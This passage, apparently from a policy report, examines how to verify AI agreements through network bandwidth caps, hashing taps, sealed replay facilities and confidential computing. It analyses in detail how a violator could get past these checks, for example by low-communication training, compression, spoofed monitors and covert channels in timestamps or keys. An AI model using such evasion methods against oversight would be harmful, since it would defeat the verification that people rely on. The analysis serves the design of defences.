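| Text inference | about 10 kB/s |
| Image inference | peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Video inference | below 1 MB/s, in widely spaced bursts |
| Low-communication training | peaks of 150–200 MB/s, nothing in between |

The training figure is high partly because the software split each model across both servers, so weights as well as gradients crossed the cable at every step. But even a much lower figure would be easy to distinguish from 10 kB/s.

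Based on these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB/s between nodes, which the verifier could use as an alarm or as a hard cap. A second alarm goes off when more than 2 GB pass within an hour. This averages 0.56 MB/s, so it is the stricter limit for a steady flow.

Image traffic comes closest to causing a false alarm. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe it as roughly an order of magnitude below training traffic, although their own measurements put it about 3,000 times lower. It still peaked at 70 per cent of the limit at one image every two seconds, so a moderately busier server would exceed the limit. The limit also doesn't carry over to larger machines, since the 72-GPU rack in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate needs 1.4 MB/s for text alone. They recommend adjusting the limit to the number of requests and the kind of content, so the parties would have to negotiate it for each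 type of cluster.

### Training with rare exchanges

The experiment used DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method Google researchers introduced in 2023. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their updates. Sarbakysh and Moskvin had the servers exchange updates once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still produced a spike that set off the alarm.

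Later versions of DiLoCo produce smaller traffic spikes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that the original reduces total traffic but not its peaks, while a streaming version reduces both by exchanging different parts of the model at different times as training continues. The timing of the exchanges is also an unreliable sign. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the machines that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and that an operator can vary the interval. An alarm for spikes is therefore a weak defence, so the verifier has to rely on a hard cap or on the total volume.

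How well would a hard cap of 1 MB/s work? The updates for an 8-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, take up 16 gigabytes:

16 GB ÷ 1 MB/s = 16,000 s ≈ 4.4 hours

In ordinary training, this delay would follow every step, so a run with ten-second steps would take about 1,600 times as long, which makes it impractical. If the chips exchange data only once every 500 steps, they compute for 5,000 seconds between exchanges, and the run takes about four times as long, or three times if the exchange overlaps with the computation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect a reasonable limit to slow training by a factor of about 100, but this one slows the method they tested by far less.

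Compression weakens the cap further. Rahman (2026) reports in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the developers of Covenant-72B, a model trained on distributed hardware, compressed their updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. At that rate, the exchange for the 8-billion-parameter model would take less than two minutes, but a model of that size fits inside a single server and so is of little concern to an agreement on frontier models. The effect is more troubling for a 671-billion-parameter model, because compression would cut one exchange from 15.5 days to about two and a half hours. The run would then take two to three times as long as it would without a cap.

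*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows for such methods by assuming that a violator could exchange data 100 times less often and send 100 times less each time. This reduces the traffic for training Llama 3.1 405B from 131 GB/s to 13.1 MB/s. The paper suggests capping each group of 128 chips at one megabit per second (125 kB/s), which would slow even this training about 100-fold. If exchanges were instead 500 times less frequent and 146 times smaller, training would need only 1.8 MB/s, and the same cap would slow it only about 14-fold. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's rack needs 1.4 MB/s for inference, so the gap between training and inference traffic, on which the mechanism depends, would almost disappear.

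This calculation is pessimistic because it multiplies savings from separate experiments, and nobody has shown that a very large model can be trained with 500 steps between exchanges without getting worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested long intervals with eight copies of a model on 100 Mb/s links. When the copies exchanged updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 100, the share of time the GPUs were busy rose from 36 to 85 per cent, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 18.65 to 28.17.

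The verifier could also lower the cap, because text compresses well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses 17 bits per token but says that less than one bit would probably be enough in practice. At one bit per token, the 72-GPU rack would need 90 kB/s, and a cap set there would slow the compressed training by a factor of about 20. The operator would have to install compression on both sides of the capped link, and compression would help much less with images.

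Splitting the model itself is a less promising way around the cap. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few layers of the model and passes activations to the next group. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a chain of 128 groups that exchange 5,000 numbers per token through links capped at 125 kB/s. The chain could process 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 2.6 million tokens per second, roughly 2,000 times the compressed rate.

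Opinions on the mechanism differ. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says distributed training is unlikely to close the gap between gradients and tokens. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Ramiah and colleagues, who find networking restrictions of "increasingly questionable" use because large-scale training can now manage with a hundredth of the bandwidth. A hundredfold saving is not enough to defeat a well-chosen cap, but the combined savings might be, and the critics are probably right about any cap that stays fixed for years. The parties would need a procedure for lowering the cap as training methods improve.

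A cap set at ordinary internet speeds would be too high. Rahman simulated large training runs spread across sites with 100 Mb/s connections, a hundred times the suggested cap, and found that they cost about three times as much as training in one place. Network delay made no significant difference.

### Limiting the memory behind each link

Another design relies mainly on memory limits to prevent training. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes dividing a data centre into racks of 72 GPUs and capping each rack's traffic at 1 Gb/s. That is 1,000 times the cap suggested for Llama, and it leaves room for images and encryption. At this speed, low-communication training would work well for any model that fits in a single rack's memory, so the design is meant to stop only the training of models much larger than those the racks serve.

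Lucid Computing considers a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times its estimate for current frontier models. It estimates that training the model would require 480 terabytes of memory, several times as much as inference, because the chips also store gradients and records of past corrections. A rack has 13.5 terabytes of fast GPU memory, so one copy of the model would occupy 36 racks. DiLoCo doesn't help in this case because it only reduces how often complete copies exchange data, and the traffic within each copy would still have to pass through the capped links at every step.

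The racks would also receive all their data through a router that sends each request to a randomly chosen rack, so a rack that holds one part of a model could not reliably reach the rack with the next part. Lucid Computing estimates that, with both measures, the forbidden run would need at least 350 times as many GPU-hours as without them.

The slowdown might be as small as 25-fold if the operator could decide which racks share a router, so the design calls for racks to be assigned at random under an auditor's control and reshuffled regularly. Lucid Computing has not built the system or let anyone attack it, and the estimates come from an analysis that Anthropic's Claude produced at its request. The design would also burden operators, because the racks could only answer requests. Any web search or program that a model calls would have to run elsewhere, with the result sent back as a new request.

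### What a limit cannot establish

The prototype by Sarbakysh and Moskvin runs on the prover's own machines, so the prover can change the software to report whatever the verifier wants to see. They call it "trivially spoofable" and present it as a confidence-building measure that engineers could install in a few weeks. They want secure versions built before rival states rely on them. They report that the engineering firm Amodo has built a hardware prototype that limits traffic at the server-tray level using data processing units (network cards with their own processors).

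The monitor reports only every 15 seconds, so the rate alarm can miss a short burst, although the hourly total still includes it. A hard cap in hardware would also solve this problem, because it applies at every moment. But the cap has to cover every connection, including slow management ports, and the prototype measures only the main network card and the links inside each server.

Permitted work sometimes needs high speed too. A server has to load a model before it can answer questions, and at one megabit per second, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a physical switch that opens a fast connection periodically, for instance every 48 hours. But this would also let copies of a model in training exchange their updates. In a safer arrangement proposed by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, a server that the verifier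 trusts receives the weights, checks them and passes them on. It also helps that loading a model moves data in only one direction, while training moves it in both.

The more serious gaps arise because the whole argument assumes pre-training, in which a developer builds a model from scratch and updates all its weights. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, so most of the work is inference rather than conventional training. LoRA, another common method, trains only a small set of added weights, which makes the updates much smaller. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a limit would stop either method. If the work fits inside one unit, the limit doesn't affect it, and more of it will fit as racks grow. A state could use either method to make a permitted model considerably more capable.

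A verifier also can't use a limit to determine which model is running, or to tell an approved model from a forbidden one of similar size, or a permitted use from fraud. Cankaya expects that totals such as the split between training and inference will not be enough against covert development or deployment, so he wants evidence that identifies each piece of work. A limit might still be worth having for an agreement that bans only very large training runs, while the more demanding equipment is under development.

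### Limits that protect model weights

AI companies use a related measure against theft, called an egress limit, which restricts how much data can leave a data centre. Greenblatt proposed in 2024 that companies exploit the difference in size between a model's weights and its answers. A limit that leaves enough room for the answers can make smuggling out the weights very slow.

Preventing weight theft requires a stricter limit than discouraging distributed training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that a ten-hour delay for each exchange of gradients might be enough to discourage distributed training, but a company whose model could be stolen in ten hours would have poor security. A thief has to get the weights out only once, and can compress them more heavily than is possible during a training run because further training after the theft can repair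 some of the damage. The paper cites a preliminary finding by Brown and Mazieka that compression to about one bit per parameter, a sixteenth of the usual size, is probably feasible.

Egress limits are already part of security practice. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic includes them in the security measures of its ASL-3 standard, a level of protection for its more capable models.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect work on laboratory security and verification to benefit each other. The equipment may be similar, but a company's egress limit sits at the edge of the data centre and does not separate the groups of chips inside. The company can also raise the limit whenever it wants, so a verifier could not rely on it without some control over the equipment.

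## Recording traffic as hashes

Unlike a bandwidth cap, a hashing tap leaves evidence of what crossed a link. That evidence is useful only if the prover can later produce exactly the data behind each hash. The prover also needs to know that the verifier can't work out the data from the hash alone. Both conditions depend on which bytes the tap hashes and how it groups them.

### From an answer to an entry in the log

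Suppose a model starts answering a customer's question. The server puts the first token in a message of about 200 bytes and sends it in an Ethernet frame, the unit in which most data-centre networks carry data. The message is the frame's payload. The headers in front of it hold addresses, sequence numbers and other details needed for delivery.

In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a frame bound for the customer passes through the Secure Gateway Device before a gateway encrypts it. The device overwrites header fields that could hide a message and groups the frame's payload with those of other frames. Once the group is full, a processor computes a 32-byte hash of the group and sends only the hash to the verifier, over a separate fibre. A device under the prover's control re-times the hashes on the way so that their timing can't carry a message.

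The tap in Cankaya's research note also attaches a timestamp. In his later overview, he leaves the timing to the two parties, because a dishonest tap could hide information in the last digits of a very precise timestamp, which nobody can check. The verifier's log then contains only hashes and arrival times.

The tap in the overview doesn't interpret payloads, so a hash may cover part of an answer, part of a file or a mixture, and the verifier can't tell which. With only the hashes, the verifier would have to challenge long stretches of the log to be sure of getting a complete file. To help it choose what to challenge, the prover can publish a version of its manifest with rough labels, such as "answer" for one range of hashes and "file download" for the next. A private version lists the actual tokens. The public labels may be false, but the sealed facility compares them with the data when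 it handles a challenge.

### Why the data must be reproducible

Because a hash matches only an exact repeat, the tap must hash only what the prover can reproduce bit for bit. This rules out the raw signal on the fibre. Network software fills some header fields with fresh random numbers for security, and operators rarely keep headers for long. Once one of those numbers is lost, nobody can reproduce a hash that includes it. Cankaya therefore wants taps to hash only the payloads, unless the parties agree to store the headers as well. He estimates that storing the headers would roughly triple the storage needed. That seems high for streamed text, since Ethernet, IP and TCP headers usually add 54 bytes or a little more to a 200-byte message.

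Payloads can vary too. An operating system may divide the same answer into frames differently on a second run. If a frame is lost on its way to the customer, the server sends it again and the tap captures it twice. The message around each token also contains an identifier and a creation time. Amodo Design's benchmark *Network Traffic Hashing* says the most important open question is exactly how to define the hashed data.

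The prover can either store the traffic exactly as it left the building or have its systems regenerate it. Cankaya finds that many inference systems can reproduce a model's answer bit for bit if the prover has logged details such as the hardware, the exact weights and the batch size. Methods for reproducing the network traffic are less mature. Cankaya's overview mentions forthcoming research in which custom network software produced identical frames across several machines. *Fides*, an open-source testbed for verification software, reports that Amodo Design still grades reproducible network traffic as "not started". Both may be right, since a laboratory demonstration is far from a production system. Storing the traffic is the safer choice for now at the edge of a data centre, where volumes are modest.

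Fixed formats would make either method easier. Standards for digital signatures already define a canonical form for XML and JSON, two common data formats, so that equivalent documents become identical byte for byte.

### Where one hash ends and the next begins

The hash boundary is the rule that decides which frames go into which hash. Cankaya and colleagues illustrate it with groups of 150 frames and two answers of 120 and 70 tokens, with one token in each frame. The first answer fills 120 places in the first group, and the second answer takes the remaining 30 and continues in the next group:

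| Hash | First answer | Second answer | Later traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | tokens 1–120 | tokens 1–30 | none |
| *h*₂ | none | tokens 31–70 | 110 frames |

The prover has to record these positions. If the verifier challenges *h*₁, the prover looks up both prompts and both answers and sends them to the facility, which rebuilds the 150 frames and hashes them again.

A busy cluster serves thousands of answers at once, whereas the example assumes that the second answer starts when the first has finished. Cankaya's unit of 256 GPUs produces 385,000 tokens per second, so 150 frames pass in 0.4 milliseconds. Each user receives a new token only every 10 to 100 milliseconds, so nearly every frame in a group would belong to a different answer. The facility would have to replay parts of about 150 answers to check one hash. The device could instead keep a separate group for each connection, but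 it would then have to manage thousands of unfinished hashes, and the parties would need a rule for answers that end before their group is full.

Putting more frames in each group produces fewer hashes but requires more recomputation per challenge. Hashing every frame separately therefore requires the least recomputation, whereas checking a single hash of a month's traffic would mean recomputing the whole month.

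Moderately large groups are practical if the verifier checks only a sample of them. If one frame in a thousand is false and the false frames are scattered at random, about 14 per cent of 150-frame groups contain at least one false frame. Challenging twenty groups then gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a false frame. Those groups contain 3,000 frames, about as many as the verifier would need to check if it sampled frames individually. If the false frames come in long runs, the verifier needs about 3,000 groups, or 450,000 frames, which a cluster of 100,000 GPUs sends in about two milliseconds. Cankaya's overview does not settle the best group size.

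If group boundaries are set by counting frames, the tap must also capture every frame. One missed frame makes its group's hash wrong and shifts every later boundary by one frame, unless the count restarts at agreed times.

### How much each side has to store

Cankaya and colleagues calculate the storage for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs under deliberately wasteful assumptions. Each GPU produces 2,000 tokens per second, each token travels in its own frame, and the tap hashes every frame separately:

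100,000 × 2,000 = 2 × 10^8 frames/s

2 × 10^8 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 frames per year

The verifier would receive about 200 petabytes (PB) of hashes a year at 32 bytes per hash, and the prover would have to keep about 1,260 PB of messages at 200 bytes per message.

Larger groups reduce the verifier's share in proportion, and hash trees reduce it much further. In a hash tree (or Merkle tree), the tap hashes each frame, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash, the root, remains. A change to any frame changes the root, so the tap only has to send the root. To show later that a frame was in the tree, the prover supplies the frame and one neighbouring hash from each level. If the tree covers all the frames of one second, the proof for one frame needs 28 hashes, or 896 bytes.

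| Scheme | Verifier's storage per year |
|---|---|
| One hash per frame | 200 PB |
| One hash per 150 frames | 1.3 PB |
| One tree root per second | 1 gigabyte |

A reader of Amodo Design's post suggested trees or chains of hashes for this reason, since the prover has to keep the original data anyway. They require roughly one extra hash calculation per frame and are less tolerant of errors. If the tap misses a frame, the root for that whole second won't match the prover's record, though the prover would notice immediately because it receives a copy of every root.

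Neither method reduces the prover's share. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing the 1,260 PB would cost €22.5 million, using 28-terabyte hard drives at €500 each, which they put below 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. If the data centre cost as much per GPU as Colossus 1, one year of records would add about half a per cent to its cost and five years about 2.5 per cent, not counting backup copies and the servers that hold the drives.

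The prover can avoid most of this storage by keeping only the tokens from each message. At four bytes per token, a year of answers takes up about 25 PB, provided that the prover can reconstruct the identifiers and times in each message. Prompts would then take up more space than answers. If they contain 20 times as many tokens, they need about 500 PB a year. Cankaya and colleagues treat prompts as negligible even at that ratio, but their comparison effectively counts a token as one byte. Much of the prompt data would be conversation history that customers resend with each new question, and the prover could store it once.

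For some companies, having to keep the data may be a bigger problem than the cost. According to Cankaya's research note, privacy-focused providers protect their customers by keeping no logs and erasing data immediately. A provider that does this could not answer a challenge months later. Data retention laws also differ between countries.

### Guessing a text from its hash

Nobody can reverse a hash function, but a verifier can guess a text, hash it and check whether the result appears in the log. This dictionary attack works well on short texts. A language model typically has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covers one token in a predictable message, the verifier needs only 200,000 hashes to build a table that reveals every token in every answer.

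Each further token multiplies the possibilities by 200,000. Cankaya and colleagues assume an attacker with one specialised chip that computes 200 trillion hashes per second, a speed they take from Bitcoin mining. In a month, it could try about 5.2 × 10^20 texts. The number of tokens *n* that it could cover follows from:

200,000^*n* = 5.2 × 10^20, so *n* ≈ 3.9

A thousand such chips would raise this only to 4.5. But real answers are not random strings, and most tokens can't sensibly follow the one before. If the attacker has to consider only the 1,000 likeliest tokens at each step, the equation becomes:

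1,000^*n* = 5.2 × 10^20, so *n* ≈ 6.9

Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, which users would hardly notice, or hashing about 100 frames together.

Ten tokens is probably too few. An attacker could use a language model to try the most likely texts first, and good models often narrow the next token down to far fewer than 1,000 candidates. The estimate cited earlier for bandwidth caps was less than one bit per token. Even at one bit, each extra token only doubles the number of likely texts, so a month of guessing would cover about 69 tokens. This is an extreme case, because producing the guesses would take much longer than hashing them. However, a stock phrase, such as a standard refusal, is easy to guess at any length. Groups of 100 frames or more are a better remedy, especially if they mix several customers' answers, because the verifier would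 have to guess all the pieces and their order at once. Separate groups for each connection would make replay easier but lose that protection.

Unpredictable details in the messages also make the attack harder. Cankaya and colleagues point out that it fails if the verifier doesn't know the timestamps and other metadata in the hashed data. But their sample message gives its creation time only to the second, and the verifier knows roughly when the hash arrived, so it could try each likely time. A long random identifier would be much harder to guess, but a standard format designed to save storage might leave it out.

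Hash trees largely avoid the problem because only their roots leave the building. But the proof for a single frame includes the hash of the frame next to it, so the proof should stay inside the sealed facility.

### Choosing a hash function

Networks already use fast checksums to detect damaged data, but these don't stop deliberate fraud. CRC32, a common checksum, is so predictable that someone who changes a message can calculate a few extra characters that restore the original checksum. Amodo Design gives the example of two payment orders to Alice, one for 1,000 and one for 9,000, with different padding and the same CRC32. A prover could send one text and later show the verifier the other. With a cryptographic hash function, nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash.

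The hash must also be long enough that two different frames are unlikely to share one. On a 400 Gb/s link full of the smallest frames, about 595 million per second, Amodo Design estimates that a chance match would take nine seconds with a 64-bit hash and about 1,200 years with a 128-bit hash. It therefore sets 128 bits as the minimum. That is enough against accidental matches, but not against a prover who deliberately searches for one. The chip from the guessing attack could find a matching pair for an ordinary 128-bit hash in about 32 hours. The 256 bits that Cankaya and colleagues assume would make such a search infeasible.

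Some of the fastest functions, including AES-GMAC and SipHash, are keyed, meaning they mix a secret key into the calculation. Only someone with the key can compute or check the result. Amodo Design sees this as an advantage because the prover can't forge entries in the log if only the verifier's tap has the key.

But a prover without the key can't recompute the hashes to confirm that the tap sends nothing else, and the Secure Gateway Device depends on that check. Sharing the key doesn't help, because neither function is designed to withstand an attacker who knows it. With AES-GMAC, a prover who had the key could easily construct false data to match a value already in the log, so even revealing the key afterwards would be dangerous. The device therefore needs a public hash function such as SHA-256, SHA-3 or BLAKE3, which both parties can compute but for which neither can feasibly construct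 false data to match a logged hash.

### Hashing at 400 gigabits per second

Amodo Design tested whether ordinary hardware can hash all the traffic on a full 400 Gb/s link, a common speed between racks in AI data centres. It listed six candidate algorithms (BLAKE3, SHA-256, SHA-512, SHA3-256, AES-GMAC and SipHash) and reported measurements for BLAKE3 and several variants of AES-GMAC and SipHash.

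The initial test used no network: a server with a 32-core, 64-thread AMD processor hashed data already in its memory. The fastest variant of SipHash exceeded 400 Gb/s at every input size, down to 64 bytes. BLAKE3 reached that speed only with inputs larger than about four kilobytes.

In the live test, a second server sent traffic over a real link, and the AMD server had to receive each frame, remove the headers and hash the payload. The handling of frames now took up much of the processor's time:

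| Frame size | Result on the 32-core server |
|---|---|
| 64 and 128 bytes | No function kept up |
| 512 bytes | No function kept up, but the gap was smaller |
| 1,500 bytes | SipHash kept up with 48 threads, AES-GMAC with 63 |
| 4,096 bytes | AES-GMAC kept up with 16 threads, SipHash with 32 |
| 9,000 bytes | All functions kept up, including BLAKE3 |

With 64-byte packets, the sending server could not fill the link, and the hashing could not keep up even with the traffic that arrived. Removing the headers made little difference to the speed.

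Amodo Design considers frames of at least 1,500 bytes realistic, and AI clusters use frames of up to about 9,000 bytes for large internal transfers. Streamed answers use smaller frames. A 200-byte message with its headers falls between 128 and 512 bytes, the range in which the server lost data. This loss matters less at the edge than it seems, because the links there need not be full. A unit of 256 GPUs sends 385,000 such frames per second, while a full 400 Gb/s link carries about 94 million 512-byte frames per second.

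The two fastest functions are the keyed ones, which is a bigger concern for the Secure Gateway Device. BLAKE3, the only public function with reported measurements, was the slowest at ordinary frame sizes. Hashing messages in groups might solve this, since 150 messages of 200 bytes make a 30-kilobyte input, well within the range where BLAKE3 reached full speed in memory. The live test hashed each frame separately, so it doesn't show whether grouping would help.

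Amodo Design also tried NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor, which would take up much less space than a server. The card's 16 general-purpose cores were too slow with every function. Its built-in encryption circuit, which can compute AES-GMAC, ran at about 162 Gb/s whatever the frame size. The memory is the bottleneck, because the circuit has to read each frame from the card's memory and write it back. NVIDIA advertises 400 Gb/s for encryption, but in that mode the card processes frames as they pass, and the software receives only a report of whether each one was valid, without the value that the log needs.

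A server on every link might be acceptable at the edge, but not for the 10,000 or more links inside a large cluster. Amodo Design concludes that some verification plans will probably need FPGAs or custom chips, and it intends to build an FPGA prototype. Cankaya's research note suggests that FPGAs have enough capacity. One published circuit for SHA-3 processes about 34 Gb/s, and twelve copies would handle 400 Gb/s on 13 per cent of an FPGA that costs about $4,000. Adding the circuits that read the headers keeps the share below 25 per cent. For the smallest frames, about 20 copies of the SHA-3 circuit should be enough, taking up a fifth of the chip. More are needed because SHA3-256 takes in 136 bytes at a time, and a short payload wastes most of that. However, these figures combine separate results, and Cankaya says he knows of no commercial product that hashes traffic this way.

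### Encrypted traffic

A tap behind the decrypting gateway receives readable traffic unless the operator also encrypts connections inside the building. If the operator does encrypt them, the tap hashes the encrypted data, and the prover keeps the session keys, the temporary keys that protect individual connections. The prover gives these keys to the sealed facility once the connections have closed and the keys no longer protect live traffic.

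Encryption also makes guessing useless, since a verifier without the key can't predict the encrypted form of even a one-word answer. But a prover who chooses the keys freely could hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the two parties generate the keys together from random numbers that each contributes. If the verifier learned the keys that way, encryption would no longer protect against guessing.

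Confidential computing, which keeps the keys in hardware that the operator cannot access, is harder to accommodate. If the hardware deletes the keys after each session, neither the prover nor the chip's manufacturer can recover them. The prover could still produce encrypted data that match the hash, but nobody could decrypt them.

Cankaya discusses several ways around this, all with drawbacks. The parties could ban this kind of encryption on tapped links, which would remove the customer's protection against a dishonest operator. They could run the compliance checks inside the protected hardware, but then both states would have to trust its manufacturer. Or an active tap could decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic, but the device would be more complex and would add some delay.

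Cankaya argues that the taps would partly replace the lost protection, because an operator who stole customers' data would have to send it out through a tap. This safeguard is weaker because it detects theft only afterwards, and only if someone examines the right part of the record. Few AI clusters now depend on such encryption. Cankaya expects NVIDIA's version to slow large training jobs until at least its Rubin generation of chips, so the problem will probably grow as new hardware replaces old.

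### Existing taps in finance and government

Stock exchanges have the closest equivalent in regular use. At the German exchange, 60 Arista devices copy, timestamp and store the network traffic. MiFID II, the European Union's financial-markets law, requires timestamped records that regulators can examine. As in an AI agreement, some of those being monitored have a motive to hide what they do. In 2013, the US futures regulator ordered Panther Energy Trading and its head to pay $2.8 million for spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel.

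Other commercial taps come close to what an AI cluster would need. LDA's NeoTap X records a full 100 Gb/s link with timestamps precise to 100 picoseconds and has 60 terabytes of storage for evidence. Napatech sells network cards that capture two 200 Gb/s links without loss.

Classified networks offer a precedent for protection against tampering. The German company Infodas makes an FPGA-based network card approved for German, EU and NATO data up to SECRET. Infodas loads the final circuit design in a secure facility after the chip is manufactured, so a saboteur at the factory would not know which circuits to attack. Everfox's *High Speed Verifier Turnkey Datasheet* (2025) describes a related device for links between separate secure networks. The device checks data in fixed hardware logic and blocks all ordinary internet protocols.

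These products show that fast, reliable taps exist, but their owners generally trust them. An exchange runs its own taps in its own building, where traders can't reach them. In an AI agreement, the observed party controls the building and also fears that the tap will be used to spy on it. The financial devices also keep the traffic itself, whereas an AI tap would pass on only hashes. Few companies have reported work on hash-only taps for this setting. Amodo Design has published measurements. Ulyssean, which Entrepreneur First lists as a 2025 start-up building hardware and software for AI data centres, appears to have released none for a network tap.

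## Re-running recorded work without exposing secrets

A log of hashes becomes evidence when the verifier picks an entry and the prover has to account for it. In the procedure Cankaya describes in his overview, the verifier sends the chosen hashes to a sealed facility inside the prover's data centre, over a fibre that carries light in only one direction because the sending end has no receiver and the receiving end has no laser. The prover then supplies the original data, the manifest entries that explain them, and the details needed to repeat the computation: the exact weights, the type of chip, the software versions, the batch size and the way the model was split across chips.

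The facility hashes the data again, reassembles the customers' answers from the frames, replays them and screens them against the rules. If it finds nothing wrong, it releases only the challenged hashes. If it finds a violation, it can release the hashes of the suspicious data, but not the data itself.

A check can end early if the data are missing or the replay fails. Cankaya adds a third case, in which the facility's computers disagree with each other. The facility then releases no verdict, and the disagreement triggers an investigation.

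### How many records to check

The sampling formula, 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*, follows from the chance of missing every false record. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, a random draw is genuine with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* independent draws are all genuine with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. In the example from Cankaya and colleagues, with one false record in a thousand, 3,200 challenges all miss with probability 0.999^3,200, or about 4 per cent, which leaves a 96 per cent chance of detection. For a 95 per cent chance, the verifier needs about 3/*f* checks. Cankaya's overview gives the largest share of false records that could remain, at 95 per cent confidence, after an audit that finds none:

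| Records checked | Largest remaining share of false records |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A small share of the traffic can still be a lot of data. The 100,000-GPU cluster in Cankaya and colleagues' storage estimate sends about 3.5 petabytes a day, so a stolen one-terabyte model would make up 0.03 per cent of a day's traffic. If the verifier checked 3,200 equal-sized records from that day, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of finding a piece of the model. Spreading those checks over a year's traffic would cut the chance to about 0.25 per cent. The verifier therefore needs a fresh sample every day or so, and even then it will almost never find a violation as small as one forbidden answer.

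The formula also assumes, among other things, that the prover cannot predict which records the verifier will choose. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking training runs, bases the choice on a number that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. This would also prevent a verifier from singling out a particular customer, though the verifier could no longer follow up a suspicion.

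The verifier must draw records independently, because it would learn little about the rest of the day from 3,200 neighbouring records captured in the same second. The taps must also capture all traffic, because the verifier can't sample traffic that never passed a tap.

Cankaya's calculation also assumes that a check always detects a false record. If replay catches only half of the false records checked, 3,200 checks give an 80 per cent chance of detection instead of 96. If some trick evades replay every time, more checks don't help.

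The same calculation applies to honest faults. If one honest record in a thousand fails because of a software error, an honest prover has a 96 per cent chance of failing at least one of 3,200 checks. An error rate of one in a million would reduce this to 0.3 per cent, so the error rate has to be far lower than the rate of cheating the system is meant to detect.

### Inside the sealed facility

Cankaya's facility contains at least three small clusters, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They come from different suppliers and run different software, so one flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Optical splitters give each cluster the same input, and each runs the whole check. Nothing leaves the facility until their results agree. Equipment controlled by the prover then re-sends the verdict, which removes any signal hidden in the light or the timing,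 and both sides receive a copy.

The limits on what can leave the verifier's cluster in the facility are much stricter than those at the edge of the data centre, because the cluster works directly on weights and customers' data. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. It is hard to rule out that the cluster could deliberately return a wrong result, so that the missing verdict tells the verifier one bit about the data. Cankaya wants the parties to agree on how many such faults they will tolerate.

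One bit per fault is an underestimate of the leak if the facility answers challenges one at a time. If one out of 3,200 challenges fails, its position in the list can carry almost 12 bits. A single verdict for the whole list would reduce the leak to one bit, but would also give an honest verifier less information.

Processors fast enough to run a large model are too complex for either side to trust fully, so Cankaya splits each cluster into a small, simple "instructor" and a fast "executor" that nobody has to trust. The instructor passes on the prompt and the model but withholds the answer the prover recorded. A compromised executor can't fake a match to an answer it has never received, so it has to do the computation correctly.

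This arrangement lets the facility use the same kind of chip as the prover, which saves a great deal of computation. Suppose each of 3,200 hashes covers pieces of 150 answers, and each answer has 500 tokens. At 2,000 tokens per second per GPU, replaying all the answers takes about 33 GPU-hours, not counting the prompts. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that emulating an AI chip on other hardware takes around 10,000 times the computing resources of using the chip itself. At that rate, finishing the replay in a day would require the equivalent of 14,000 GPUs instead of two.

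Nuclear arms control has used simpler facilities of this kind. Cankaya cites CIVET, a system that used simple, inspectable hardware to analyse radiation measurements from warheads and gave inspectors only a yes or a no. CIVET had one narrow task, while a facility for AI has to run large models and new screening programs.

It is also unclear where the facility should be. If every data centre had one, no secrets would have to leave the building, but there would be more sites to guard. Baker and colleagues describe shared "trusted clusters", where the verifier supplies and operates the computers while the prover controls an outer room, searches people on their way out and blocks radio signals. A few shared sites would be easier to protect, but the prover would have to send its most sensitive data to them.

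### Confidential computing

Confidential computing could replace the three clusters with a single machine. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor and publishes certificates for the public keys derived from them. As *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains, the processor hashes each layer of software it loads and signs a report of the hashes. Both sides can check this report before the prover sends any data, and the hardware then keeps the operator from reading the machine's memory.

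This already works for commercial models. Google DeepMind (2026) described a pilot in August in which outside evaluators tested one of its models in such an enclave. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the evaluators as the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, and the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the responses.

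Tinfoil (2026), a company that offers confidential computing, cites a test in which the technology made a model with about 744 billion parameters run 33 to 38 per cent slower. The model had interpretability tools attached, and Tinfoil says the slowdown is higher than usual. The test used eight H200 GPUs, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* said as recently as April 2026 that confidential computing did not support more than one GPU at a time. Eight GPUs are enough to replay most inference, but not a large training run.

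Rival states would find this guarantee hard to trust because it comes from the manufacturer. The Google pilot ran in Google's cloud, so the evaluators relied on the chips to protect their prompts from the company that owned both the model and the building. A rival state would have much more reason than they did to suspect a back door. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that designers of these systems have traded resistance to physical attacks for speed, which is a serious weakness when one of the adversaries houses the machine.

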